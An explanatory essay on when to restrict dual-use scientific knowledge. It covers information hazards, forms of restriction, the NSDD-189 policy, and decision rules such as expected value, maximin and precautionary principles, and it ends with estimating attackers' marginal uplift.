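# Restricting access to dual-use knowledge: how caution is weighed against openness, and what over-restriction costs

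## What is being decided, and the two ways to get it wrong

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that people can use for good or for serious harm. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine can help a laboratory improve the vaccine and help an attacker defeat it. Parts of nuclear physics, chemistry, cryptography and software security are also dual-use, as are AI systems that can explain such work to anyone who asks. Governments, funding agencies, scientific journals and companies sometimes restrict who may have this knowledge. Neither they nor their critics can settle the matter by citing past events, because they usually fear a catastrophe that has never happened, while their critics usually fear losing a discovery that nobody has made yet.

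The decision-maker must choose a rule for acting when the probabilities are unknown, estimate how much harm the restriction would prevent, and find out what would be lost by imposing it. It also matters what form the restriction takes, who may impose it, and when it ends.

### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

*Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2017) traces the term "dual use" to research with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the classic example. The term could be positive, since military research sometimes yielded useful civilian products. The anthrax mailings of 2001 turned attention to biology and terrorists.

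In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, the philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) show why the distinction between civilian and military purposes is no longer enough to tell good purposes from bad. A drug supplier who released a pathogen to sell the cure would have a civilian but wicked purpose, while a military study of airborne disease might aim only at protection. On their account, the dilemma arises because someone other than the researchers might misuse the work. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control pest mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. They meant no harm, but the worry was that someone else might try something similar with smallpox.

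This broad definition of dual use covers almost all of the life sciences. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US federal advisory committee, therefore defined a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Which research qualifies depends heavily on how "reasonably" and "directly" are interpreted, and experts disagree about both.

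An information hazard is a wider notion. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of Bostrom's types matter for decisions about access:

- A data hazard lies in specific details. A burglar profits from knowing where a family keeps its money and when it will be home.
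- An idea hazard needs no details. A cook who hears that a rival serves fried ice cream can start experimenting without the recipe.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, as when a firm copies the way a competitor organises its work.

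The differences matter in practice. An editor who cuts the numbers out of a paper addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard. The attention hazard weakens the common defence that information is "already out there", because an adversary faces a vast search and gains from any hint about where to look. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, since someone who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom did not try to establish how common or serious these hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information.

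### The forms a restriction can take

The mildest restriction is delay, where a journal holds a paper back for a while, sometimes at a government's request. In 2005, a letter from a US health official led the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to postpone a paper modelling a terrorist attack on the food supply, after reporters had already received an advance copy from the journal. The virologist Michael Imperiale has defended such temporary delays as an alternative to making dangerous information freely available at once.

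Editing out details comes next. Authors and editors do this, often on official advice. The federal biosecurity board can recommend cuts but cannot order them. It recommended cuts to two disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu before journals published them. When it reviewed a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, it approved publication and suggested changes, but *Science* printed the paper without the suggested changes to the text.

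Under vetted access, a journal, database, public agency or company gives information or a tool only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies in 2016 that his journal had decided against both redacting key findings and sending them to selected readers. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep the material confidential.

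An AI system refuses certain requests because its developer chose to train or filter it that way. The place of refusals in this order is debatable, because a refusal can deny information to every user of that system but doesn't affect access through libraries or rival systems.

A funding ban, imposed by a legislature or funding agency, goes further because it can keep knowledge from being produced. In October 2014 the White House announced a pause in federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. Such experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Privately funded work and work abroad could continue.

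Legal secrecy is the strictest form of restriction. A government classifies information, or forbids its transfer under export control law, and can punish those who disobey. Even these restrictions may have gaps. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies, pointed out that US export controls do not cover exchanges among US citizens inside the country. A researcher can also take unrestricted results outside the Commerce Department's controls by lawfully posting them online, however sensitive they are.

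### Two errors

Over-restriction means limiting access to knowledge when the drawbacks outweigh the harm prevented, or limiting it more tightly than the purpose requires. Under-restriction means leaving access open when a restriction would have prevented harm that outweighed its drawbacks.

| | Over-restriction | Under-restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Researchers who lose the work; patients and defenders who never get its results | Victims of an attack or accident, perhaps in countries that had no say |
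| How visible it is | Barely: nobody can point to a discovery that nobody made | Barely, until disaster strikes; then glaring, though the link to one publication may be hard to prove |
| Whether anyone can reverse it | In part: officials can lift the rule, but they cannot give back lost years or lives | Hardly: nobody can recall what has spread, though new defences may limit the damage |

An editor can't take back a published paper but can still release a delayed one next year, which is a reasonable argument for caution. However, every month of delay also does harm, and in medicine that harm may include deaths.

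The visibility of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does, and it biases officials towards restriction. An official who allows a disaster can expect an inquiry, whereas one whose rule prevented a vaccine will probably never hear of it. Scientists have the opposite bias. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons and security laboratory, told the National Academies that researchers' enthusiasm can inflate the benefits of their work, while ignorance of what adversaries are doing leads them to discount the risk. Neither group's unaided judgement therefore deserves much trust.

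A single rule can also result in both errors. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 on dual-use biology applied to federally funded work that combined any of 15 listed agents and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. Several speakers told the National Academies that this was both too broad and too narrow, covering some harmless work and missing some worrying work. Tightening such a rule across the board would reduce one error but increase the other, while changing which work it covers might reduce both.

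### What "hypothetical" means here

A hypothetical harm here is one that has never happened, so its frequency can't be estimated from past events. It can still be plausible. For example, nobody has released a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, but doctors know well how smallpox spreads and kills.

The risk of laboratory accidents is easier to estimate than the risk of deliberate misuse. Surveys cited by the National Academies found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, with 168 deaths, and a later search covering about twenty years found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. Reporting is patchy, so the true numbers are surely higher, but these counts are enough to begin estimating a rate. For deliberate misuse, the National Academies counted one serious incident in the United States, the anthrax mailings of 2001. One event is little evidence of how often such attacks will occur,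 and even less of whether a particular published paper would help cause the next.

The National Academies separate risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where one knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Most decisions about publishing dual-use work fall under uncertainty. Many also involve a tail risk, a very unlikely outcome with very large harm. A clean record is weak evidence of safety from such an outcome, because decades without an attack could mean that attacks are nearly impossible, that they are merely rare, or that existing restrictions have worked. Some people answer with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before a threatened harm is proven. But the benefits of openness are often just as hard to quantify, so requiring proof of only the harms or only the benefits would decide the case in advance.

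### The case for openness

Open publication lets other scientists find mistakes. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), notes that much of the scientific community regards free exchange as integral to peer review and replication (repeating a study to see whether its result holds). Campbell likewise argued that outsiders can neither test nor build on a paper whose key methods have been redacted. Checking results also matters for safety, because a defence based on an unchecked result may fail when people need it.

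Discoveries also build on one another in ways that are hard to foresee. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson observed that scientists depend on earlier findings from around the world, often in seemingly unrelated fields. A list of people with a legitimate need to know may therefore leave out the person who would have made the best use of a result, because that person works in a field the list-maker never considered.

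Openness also serves public accountability. Taxpayers fund much research and have a claim to its results, which is one reason the US government requires free public access to publications from work it funds. They also have an interest in knowing what risks others take on their behalf. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed a classified US biodefence project to produce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but permits work for protective purposes, and outsiders cannot judge whether a project is protective if they do not know it exists.

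Openness also has a basis in human rights law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Governments that join also commit to respecting the freedom that scientific research requires. Article 4 permits limits on the right only if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only the general welfare. The United States has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

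Miller and Selgelid add that freedom of inquiry is good in itself, and they infer a presumption in favour of research. Anyone who wants to restrict a piece of work must therefore give a reason specific to that work. Most of the disagreement is over how strong that reason must be, which the presumption alone does not settle.

### NSDD-189, the American rule

The best-known official statement of the case is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The White House (1985) presented it as a response to fears that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries would stifle the free exchange of basic science.

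The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) acknowledges that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, and that a small but significant part of its intelligence effort was aimed at universities and federal laboratories. But Corson's panel had found that technology leaked by many routes and that open science was a minor one. American strength in science, itself a part of national security, depended on the free exchange of ideas, so restricting that exchange to close a small leak would have done more harm than good.

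The resulting rule keeps the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it must consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. Officials may not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for it. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, relied on this rule in 2005 when he wrote that officials may advise a journal but cannot order it to suppress a paper merely because they find it "sensitive".

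Critics have attacked the rule both as too restrictive and as too open. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that an official memorandum on the policy did not mention preserving openness or taking care when controlling unclassified information. Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman think the rule is too open for some biology. They point out that Corson's panel had described a small "gray area" of research that might need limits short of classification, which the directive left out. Other participants in the same National Academies discussions replied that it would be better to identify the dangers and build defences, particularly now that other countries fund and publish such work.

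The biological objection has some merit. The panel's finding concerned a rival state, near-term military uses, and a comparison with other ways of obtaining technology, so it does not show that a pathogen paper would be harmless if it reached a small group with no other source.

Still, the directive has lasted. COGR, an association of research institutions, cites a finding that the government officially reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, considered in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) whether circumstances had changed enough to reopen the question, and concluded that the principles "remain valid". The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2025 that they still largely govern federal research policy, though separate rules apply to some biological work.

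The US government now mostly leaves the content of fundamental research alone and restricts the people and institutions involved in it. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. The directive allows this because it makes an exception for restrictions set by statute. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, describes American research as open and in the same passage calls for barring fundamental research funds to "high-risk entities". The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, has proposed its own limits on international partnerships. It has dropped some of its most controversial ideas, but *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International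 Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations still warn the remaining proposal could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

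## Choosing a decision rule for catastrophes that have never happened

Corson's panel had evidence of a leak and could compare it with a loss it could describe. An editor considering a paper on a vaccine-resistant virus has no such evidence, and needs a rule for acting on a danger whose probability nobody knows. There are two main kinds of rule to choose from. Expected-value rules weigh harms and benefits by their probabilities, while precautionary rules can work without probabilities.

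### Expected value and the threshold for restricting

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Douglas applies this to a scientist deciding whether to study how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. In the example, the work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not pursue the project, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

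Douglas's scientist is the only person who could make the discovery. In practice, another laboratory might make it anyway. As Douglas points out, the scientist would then be choosing between two gambles, and only the difference between them would matter.

A rule for restrictions therefore has to start from the change in risk that the restriction brings about. Call the fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe Δp, the harm of the catastrophe H, and the yearly cost of the restriction C, measured in the same unit as H. Restricting is worthwhile when

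Δp × H > C

Dividing both sides by H gives the fall in risk at which the restriction breaks even:

Δp* = C / H

Suppose a restriction delays treatments, causing 200 deaths a year, and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. Then Δp* is 200 divided by 10 million, or 2 in 100,000 a year. The restriction has to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than that. Δp is the amount by which the restriction lowers the risk, not the total risk. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000 and a restriction removed a tenth of it, Δp would be only 1 in 100,000, which is below the threshold.

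A threshold rule requires only enough evidence to judge whether Δp is above or below the threshold, but sometimes even that is unavailable. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) sets out two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on dangerous viruses will accidentally start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory operates. The virologist Ron Fouchier started with data that others had used to reach similarly alarming figures, adjusted for the special precautions in his own work, and estimated one such pandemic every 33 billion years. If stopping the work removed the whole risk, the first estimate would be at least five times the threshold in the example, and the second would be below it by a factor of more than half a million.

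### The danger that a restriction creates

The formula so far counts the catastrophe that a restriction might prevent and leaves out any catastrophe that it might help to cause. Slower research can mean later vaccines, weaker detection and unrepaired faults. Call the resulting rise in the yearly chance of catastrophe Δq. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the rule becomes

(Δp − Δq) × H > C

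and the threshold for Δp rises to C/H + Δq. If slower defence adds 1 in 100,000 a year in the example above, the restriction must now cut the risk by more than 3 in 100,000 instead of 2. If Δq is as large as Δp, the restriction fails however little it costs.

Slower defence can also make a catastrophe deadlier without making it more likely. Selgelid gives a hypothetical case in which a funder must decide whether to support gain-of-function research on H5N1 bird flu. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that the virus evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people. With the research, that chance stays the same, but half the time new control measures limit deaths to 40 million. The research also adds a 1.1% chance that an accident or a malicious act starts a pandemic, including a 0.1% chance of a strain worse than any that would have arisen in nature. Without better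 control measures, that strain would kill 2.5 billion people.

| Expected deaths | Refrain from the research | Pursue the research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 10,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Accident or malicious act | 0 | 2,660,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,660,000 |

An analyst who looked only at the second row would ban the research, and the ban would lead to an expected 340,000 additional deaths. But if accidents and attacks were about an eighth more likely than the example assumes, the ban would be expected to save lives, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of unknown attackers that precisely.

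### Looking at the worst case

Selgelid doubts that the funder should go ahead even if the figures are right. A bet on a single roll of a die that pays $20,001 on five faces and costs $100,000 on the sixth has an expected gain of 83 cents. Anyone who would have to sell a house to pay the loss would still be sensible to refuse it. Someone who could afford to play thousands of times could rely on the average, but a society can't do that when it faces a pandemic that might kill a large part of humanity.

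One alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the flu case maximin favours refraining, because the worst outcome is then 100 million deaths instead of 2.5 billion. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, so people can use it when nobody knows the odds. But it also doesn't take into account anything people do know about the odds, which leads to strange choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

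Another cautious rule, minimax regret, can lead to the opposite choice from maximin, so a request for "the cautious option" is ambiguous. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people might treat with iron acetate. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake would recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst result of treating the lake is a loss of 17 and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 12. Minimax regret compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. Treating the lake could turn out at most 5 worse than the best choice, while leaving it alone could turn out 7 worse, so this rule favors treatment.

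*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* also distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that nobody can assign precise probabilities, so it is prudent to assume unfavourable ones. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Better data would weaken only the first reason. Someone who wants to hold back a paper "until we know more" is relying on that reason, and should be able to say what finding would change their mind.

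### Precautionary principles, weak and strong

Precautionary principles come mainly from environmental policy. Regulators had often ignored early warnings about a substance because nobody had proved that it caused disease. By the time scientists had proof, as with asbestos, it was too late to prevent severe harm.

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage", but it does not require any particular step.

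The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger than the Rio Declaration. When an activity threatens human health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if the causal link is not fully established, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The Statement omits Rio's limit to serious or irreversible damage and the word "cost-effective". Applied to research, it would reverse the presumption in favour of inquiry that Miller and Selgelid defend. The burden need not mean proving absolute safety, and it gives the proponent a reason to look for evidence instead of avoiding it. But scientists cannot test whether a stranger will one day misuse a paper, unlike manufacturers, who can test whether a chemical harms rats.

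A declaration from the 1994 Seas at Risk conference is stronger still. Under it, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity whose worst case is serious enough. The philosopher Clarke, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Dual-Use Dilemma*, relates all three texts to cost–benefit analysis, the everyday form of expected-value reasoning. The Rio text requires analysts to count harms that are not yet certain. Wingspread adds a rule about who bears the burden of proof. The 1994 text replaces the analysis, since it leaves out benefits.

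In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson found that the various wordings of the precautionary principle share three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might do a certain kind of damage, and the evidence for this reaches a certain standard, then someone should apply the remedy. This structure is a useful check on precautionary arguments. For example, "This paper could help terrorists, so the journal should withhold it" contains a damage and a remedy but no standard of evidence.

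### Gardiner's core and Steel's proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a much narrower principle in 2006. Gardiner would apply maximin only where four conditions hold, which he drew from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
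- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, but Selgelid's flu case does not. Forgoing the research does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, because a natural pandemic might still kill 100 million people. People would also care a great deal about saving 60 million of those lives. Gardiner's principle would apply more naturally to a paper of little scientific interest that gave readers a realistic way to cause mass death.

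In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel argues that easy cases don't help us choose between decision rules. Almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that has few drawbacks and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so agreement there doesn't show what to do when the precaution is burdensome or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, using the varied safety habits of navigators to argue that no single rule could capture all precautionary practice.

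Steel's version of the precautionary principle has three elements. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Second, the damage, the standard of evidence and the remedy can vary from case to case. Third, the remedy must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if no less burdensome precaution passes the consistency test. A decision-maker first sets a safety target, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle's recommendations consistent.

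### A version for dual-use research

Frida Kuhlau and colleagues published a precautionary principle for the life sciences in 2011. It requires the scientific community to "develop, implement and adhere to precautious measures" where there is "serious and credible concern" that well-intended materials, technology or knowledge threaten human health and security. *Taking due care* (2008), an earlier article by the group, suggested five criteria for what counts as preventable harm and tested proposed duties of scientists against them.

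Clarke finds three possible meanings in the 2011 wording and criticises each. It may mean only that serious risks call for serious remedies, which cost–benefit analysis already implies. It may be a reminder to weigh security risks, which is useful only if scientists tend to forget them. Or it may forbid research until every concern has been met, whatever the benefits, in which case it needs a defence that Kuhlau and colleagues do not give.

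The reminder seems the most defensible reading. Clarke cites Douglas's suggestion that scientists have traditionally denied responsibility for how others use their work, and Selgelid's suggestion that biologists and bioethicists have a history of ignoring the dual-use potential of genetics. If they are right, the reminder is useful, but it doesn't help scientists who already have the risk in mind decide whether to publish.

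David Resnik, another philosopher who has applied precaution to dual-use work, calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. By "reasonable" he means, among other things, effective, proportionate, cost-effective and consistently applied. His position is close to Steel's but leaves more to judgement.

### Precaution against precaution

*The Paralyzing Principle*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2002), is the best-known attack on these principles. It argues that every course of action carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also denies them good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning.

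Even spending on safety may cause deaths, since poorer societies are less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost. A proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives annually, or as few as six, while the expense could have caused up to 30 deaths on the most pessimistic of those estimates.

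Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to one danger at a time, usually whichever comes most easily to mind. Clarke gives the example of the many Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An estimated 350 extra people died on the roads in the last three months of that year, compared with the 266 passengers and crew aboard the four hijacked planes. Clarke adds that anyone who refuses the risks of developing a vaccine accepts that people will go on dying of the disease.

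The objection does not apply to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein calls unobjectionable. Critics call that version trivial because nobody demands complete certainty before acting. Steel replies that it rules out any decision method that gives no answer when the probabilities are unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that opponents of regulation have often cited the lack of irrefutable proof as a reason not to act.

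Strong versions of the precautionary principle have more trouble, because they can recommend both taking a precaution and avoiding it. A common repair is to ignore any threat whose supporting evidence falls below a fixed standard. Steel shows that this fails when the evidence that the precaution itself might do harm also meets the standard, since the principle then contradicts itself again. Clarke adds that the standard is hard to set, because one that is too high excludes the dangers people were worried about, and one that is too low allows the contradiction to return.

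The philosopher Per Sandin also proposes a fix, judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. Antibiotics before surgery would then count as precautionary because they prevent infection, even if they also encourage resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, since there is no good reason to ignore a serious and foreseeable side effect.

Steel's consistency test does better. It rejects any standard of evidence that would also rule out the precaution it is used to justify. Suppose officials want to withhold a pathogen paper and will act on "any possibility of mass death". Withholding the paper might delay a vaccine and so also lead to mass death, so the standard rules out both choices and the officials must drop it. They might instead require "experimental evidence of a mechanism". If only the danger of misuse meets that standard, withholding passes. If the danger of delay also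 meets it, they need a different remedy, such as giving the full paper to vaccine developers but not to the public. The test answers Sunstein's objection, but only by making officials examine the dangers on both sides, which is most of what Sunstein was asking for. It may also leave them with no precaution that passes.

Defenders of precaution also argue that Sunstein's paralysis arises only if acting and not acting are about equally dangerous, and that historically this was seldom true in environmental policy. Steel examined alleged cases of excessive caution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all, or something mild and easily reversed, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delay, however, had repeatedly led to lasting harm. This is good evidence about pollution and toxic chemicals, but much weaker evidence about dual-use knowledge,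 where there is no comparable series of disasters that an earlier restriction would have prevented.

### Very small probabilities of vast harm

Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to expected-value reasoning, which counts the dangers on both sides. Its weakness is that the risk reduction needed to justify a restriction, C/H, shrinks as H grows. If the feared catastrophe would kill eight billion people, roughly everyone alive, a restriction that causes 200 deaths a year needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 40 million a year. Anyone who can imagine such a catastrophe can then propose a reduction of one in a million, which no experiment or historical record could disprove, and appear to show that the restriction would prevent forty times as many expected deaths as it causes.

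An opponent of the restriction can make the same argument by inventing an equally small chance that the lost research would have saved humanity. The decision then depends on the numbers each side makes up.

Strong precautionary principles are also vulnerable to far-fetched disasters, because their users don't have to estimate a probability. One formulation, by the philosopher Martin Peterson, rules out every option with any chance above zero of a sufficiently terrible outcome. If every option has some such chance, it rules them all out. Maximin can go wrong in a similar way, since a single far-fetched disaster is enough to determine the choice.

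Very small probabilities shouldn't be ignored just because they are small. In the earlier example, a probability of 2 in 100,000 was enough to justify a restriction that caused 200 deaths a year. Risk managers already tend to neglect unlikely outcomes that matter, such as the extreme end of climate forecasts. An invented probability deserves little weight because nothing supports it, whatever its size.

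Assuming all outcomes are equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. Hansson calls this kind of error the tuxedo fallacy, which is treating an uncertain world as though its odds were known, as they are in a casino.

Douglas proposes keeping the expected-value calculation but treating its result as an imperfect indicator. A decision-maker may then prefer an option with a somewhat lower expected value if its figures are better supported, and may give extra weight to extreme harms where people are known to underrate them. Neither side can then settle the matter with a speculative number alone. The approach is less precise, however, because Douglas offers no formula for how much to discount a poorly supported figure.

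Gardiner requires that outcomes be realistic, and Kuhlau requires that concern be credible. These requirements would also rule out most invented catastrophes, but only if the people applying them can tell a realistic danger from a fanciful one.

### What makes a threat plausible

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of precaution, despite many disagreements, agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it can justify precaution. Of the principles considered here, Resnik's has the fullest test for this. Under that test, a threat can be plausible without being probable, and the grounds for thinking it plausible may include its fit with other knowledge, its explanatory power, analogies, precedents, precision and simplicity.

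The fear that someone would repeat the mousepox experiment with smallpox shows how such a test might work. The analogy is fairly strong, because the viruses are related and the researchers used a standard technique. The intention also has some precedent, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to acquire and use anthrax and botulinum toxin. However, an attacker would first need the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities. Miller and Selgelid expected advances in DNA synthesis to make that obstacle less important. The threat therefore passes as plausible, more so for a well-equipped state than for a small group, and people who know how hard each step is could debate it productively.

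Such criteria don't include a cut-off, and where people draw the line depends partly on which mistake they fear more. Scientists usually take most care to avoid claiming an effect that does not exist (a false positive). Some defenders of precaution think regulators should take most care to avoid missing a real one, because wrongly calling a dangerous substance safe can be disastrous. Critics answer that systematically discounting the evidence on one side will distort what people believe and eventually do more harm than good.

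Toxicologists avoid this quarrel by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. Regulators can use this margin while the evidence is poor without believing that humans are 100 times more sensitive than rats, and they can change it when better evidence arrives. A journal could likewise treat a paper as risky for six months without declaring that it is risky.

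Whatever standard applies to risks should apply to benefits too. Critics of the experiments that made H5N1 spread between ferrets said the results might not hold for people, so the public health benefits were doubtful. Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall replied that if the results did not carry over, the risks were equally doubtful. Selgelid also reports the bioethicist Nicholas Evans's argument that if sceptics may ask whether misuse is a real threat or just a theoretical possibility, they should ask the same about promised vaccines.

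### Why a clean record proves little

A plausibility test can also be too strict. If it requires a precedent, it excludes every catastrophe that would be the first of its kind.

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 100,000, the chance of getting through a century without one is 99.8%. If the yearly risk were ten times greater, that chance would still be 98%. A century without a catastrophe is likely in either case, so it barely helps to distinguish between the two. It would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, which would leave a clean record only about six times in a thousand. Past safety can therefore rule out frequent catastrophes, but it is of little use in estimating the risk of rare ones, especially if the technology has changed in the meantime.

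The choice of decision rule matters most when the harm is irreversible. Critics of precaution point out that innovation proceeds by trial and error, and that many inventions that now keep people safe were once risky. This is a fair description of aircraft or surgery, where people survive the errors and learn from them, but it is a poor guide to an event that could kill a large part of humanity the first time it happens.

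There are also dangers that nobody has thought of. The European Environment Agency criticises past risk assessments for neglecting the near certainty that they did not cover some factors, and it regards surprise as inevitable. The agency also compares harmful surprises with discoveries, the welcome surprises that science exists to produce. A restriction may prevent both, so ignorance can be a reason for openness as well as for caution.

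In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher offered a more exact argument for caution. When an option is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and people may learn more later, the reversible alternative has extra value because it lets them choose later. Economists call this option value, and it exists even when people are not averse to risk.

A hypothetical example shows how much waiting for a review can be worth. Publishing a paper now would save 100 lives, but there is a 10% chance that it would also lead to 500 deaths, so the expected value is 100 − 50, or 50 lives saved. If the journal instead waited a year for a review that would show whether the paper is dangerous, publishing would save only 80 lives. The journal would then publish only if the paper proved safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 80, or 72 lives saved, which is 22 more than publishing now.

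Now suppose the journal would learn nothing from the review. Publishing after a year would be worth 80 − 50, or 30 lives, and the journal should have published at once. A delay has option value only if someone uses it to learn something. The 20 deaths during the delay are also irreversible, and some other kinds of inaction have irreversible effects too. For example, greenhouse gases emitted while governments wait for better evidence stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

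### Matching the rule to the decision

Selgelid does not think any one rule suits every case. Expected value may deserve most weight when a gamble is repeated or its worst outcome is tolerable, and maximin when the possible losses are extreme. Maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome, may even be appropriate when the stakes are low and the research has a small chance of a great reward.

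Douglas distinguishes what makes a decision right from how people should make it. Someone can believe that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value and still advise scientists not to calculate it every time, because the calculation takes effort and is prone to bias. Individual scientists might follow a simple rule, such as pursuing their work unless it breaks a regulation, while a committee with scientific, health and security expertise calculates the expected value of the regulation itself.

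Such a committee can start by comparing the net fall in risk, Δp − Δq, with the threshold C/H. If the evidence puts it clearly above or clearly below, the committee has little need for a separate precautionary principle, unless the worst outcome is so extreme that the average is a poor guide. Hopster, writing about climate, proposes precaution for situations in which cost–benefit analysis does not give a clear answer, and many dual-use decisions are of that sort. In those cases, Steel's consistency test helps the committee avoid a remedy as dangerous as the threat, and option value is a reason to prefer restrictions that can be lifted and that produce evidence while they last.

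How much weight to give the worst case is a question of values, and reasonable people disagree about it. Selgelid suggests that policymakers in a democracy should arguably follow the public's attitude to risk instead of their own.

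## Estimating how much the information would help someone do harm

The threshold rule requires an estimate of Δp, the reduction in risk from a restriction. For information, Δp depends on marginal uplift, which is how much having the information increases someone's chance of causing harm. A restriction that leaks prevents only part of this uplift. Attacks are too rare to measure uplift directly, so analysts divide a harmful act into stages and estimate each one, or give volunteers harmless tasks that resemble part of the work.

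### Stages that multiply

A would-be attacker has to intend harm, know what to do, obtain the materials, have the skill to use them, and deliver the weapon to its victims. If each figure is the chance of passing a stage after passing the ones before it, the yearly chance of a successful attack is

P = intent × knowledge × materials × skill × delivery

The invented figures below describe two attackers who face the same overall odds for different reasons.

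| Stage | Attacker who lacks skill | Attacker who lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (a serious attempt this year) | 10% | 10% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 5% |
| Materials | 50% | 50% |
| Skill | 5% | 80% |
| Delivery | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a successful attack | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| The same, if knowledge becomes certain | 5 in 10,000 | 80 in 10,000 |

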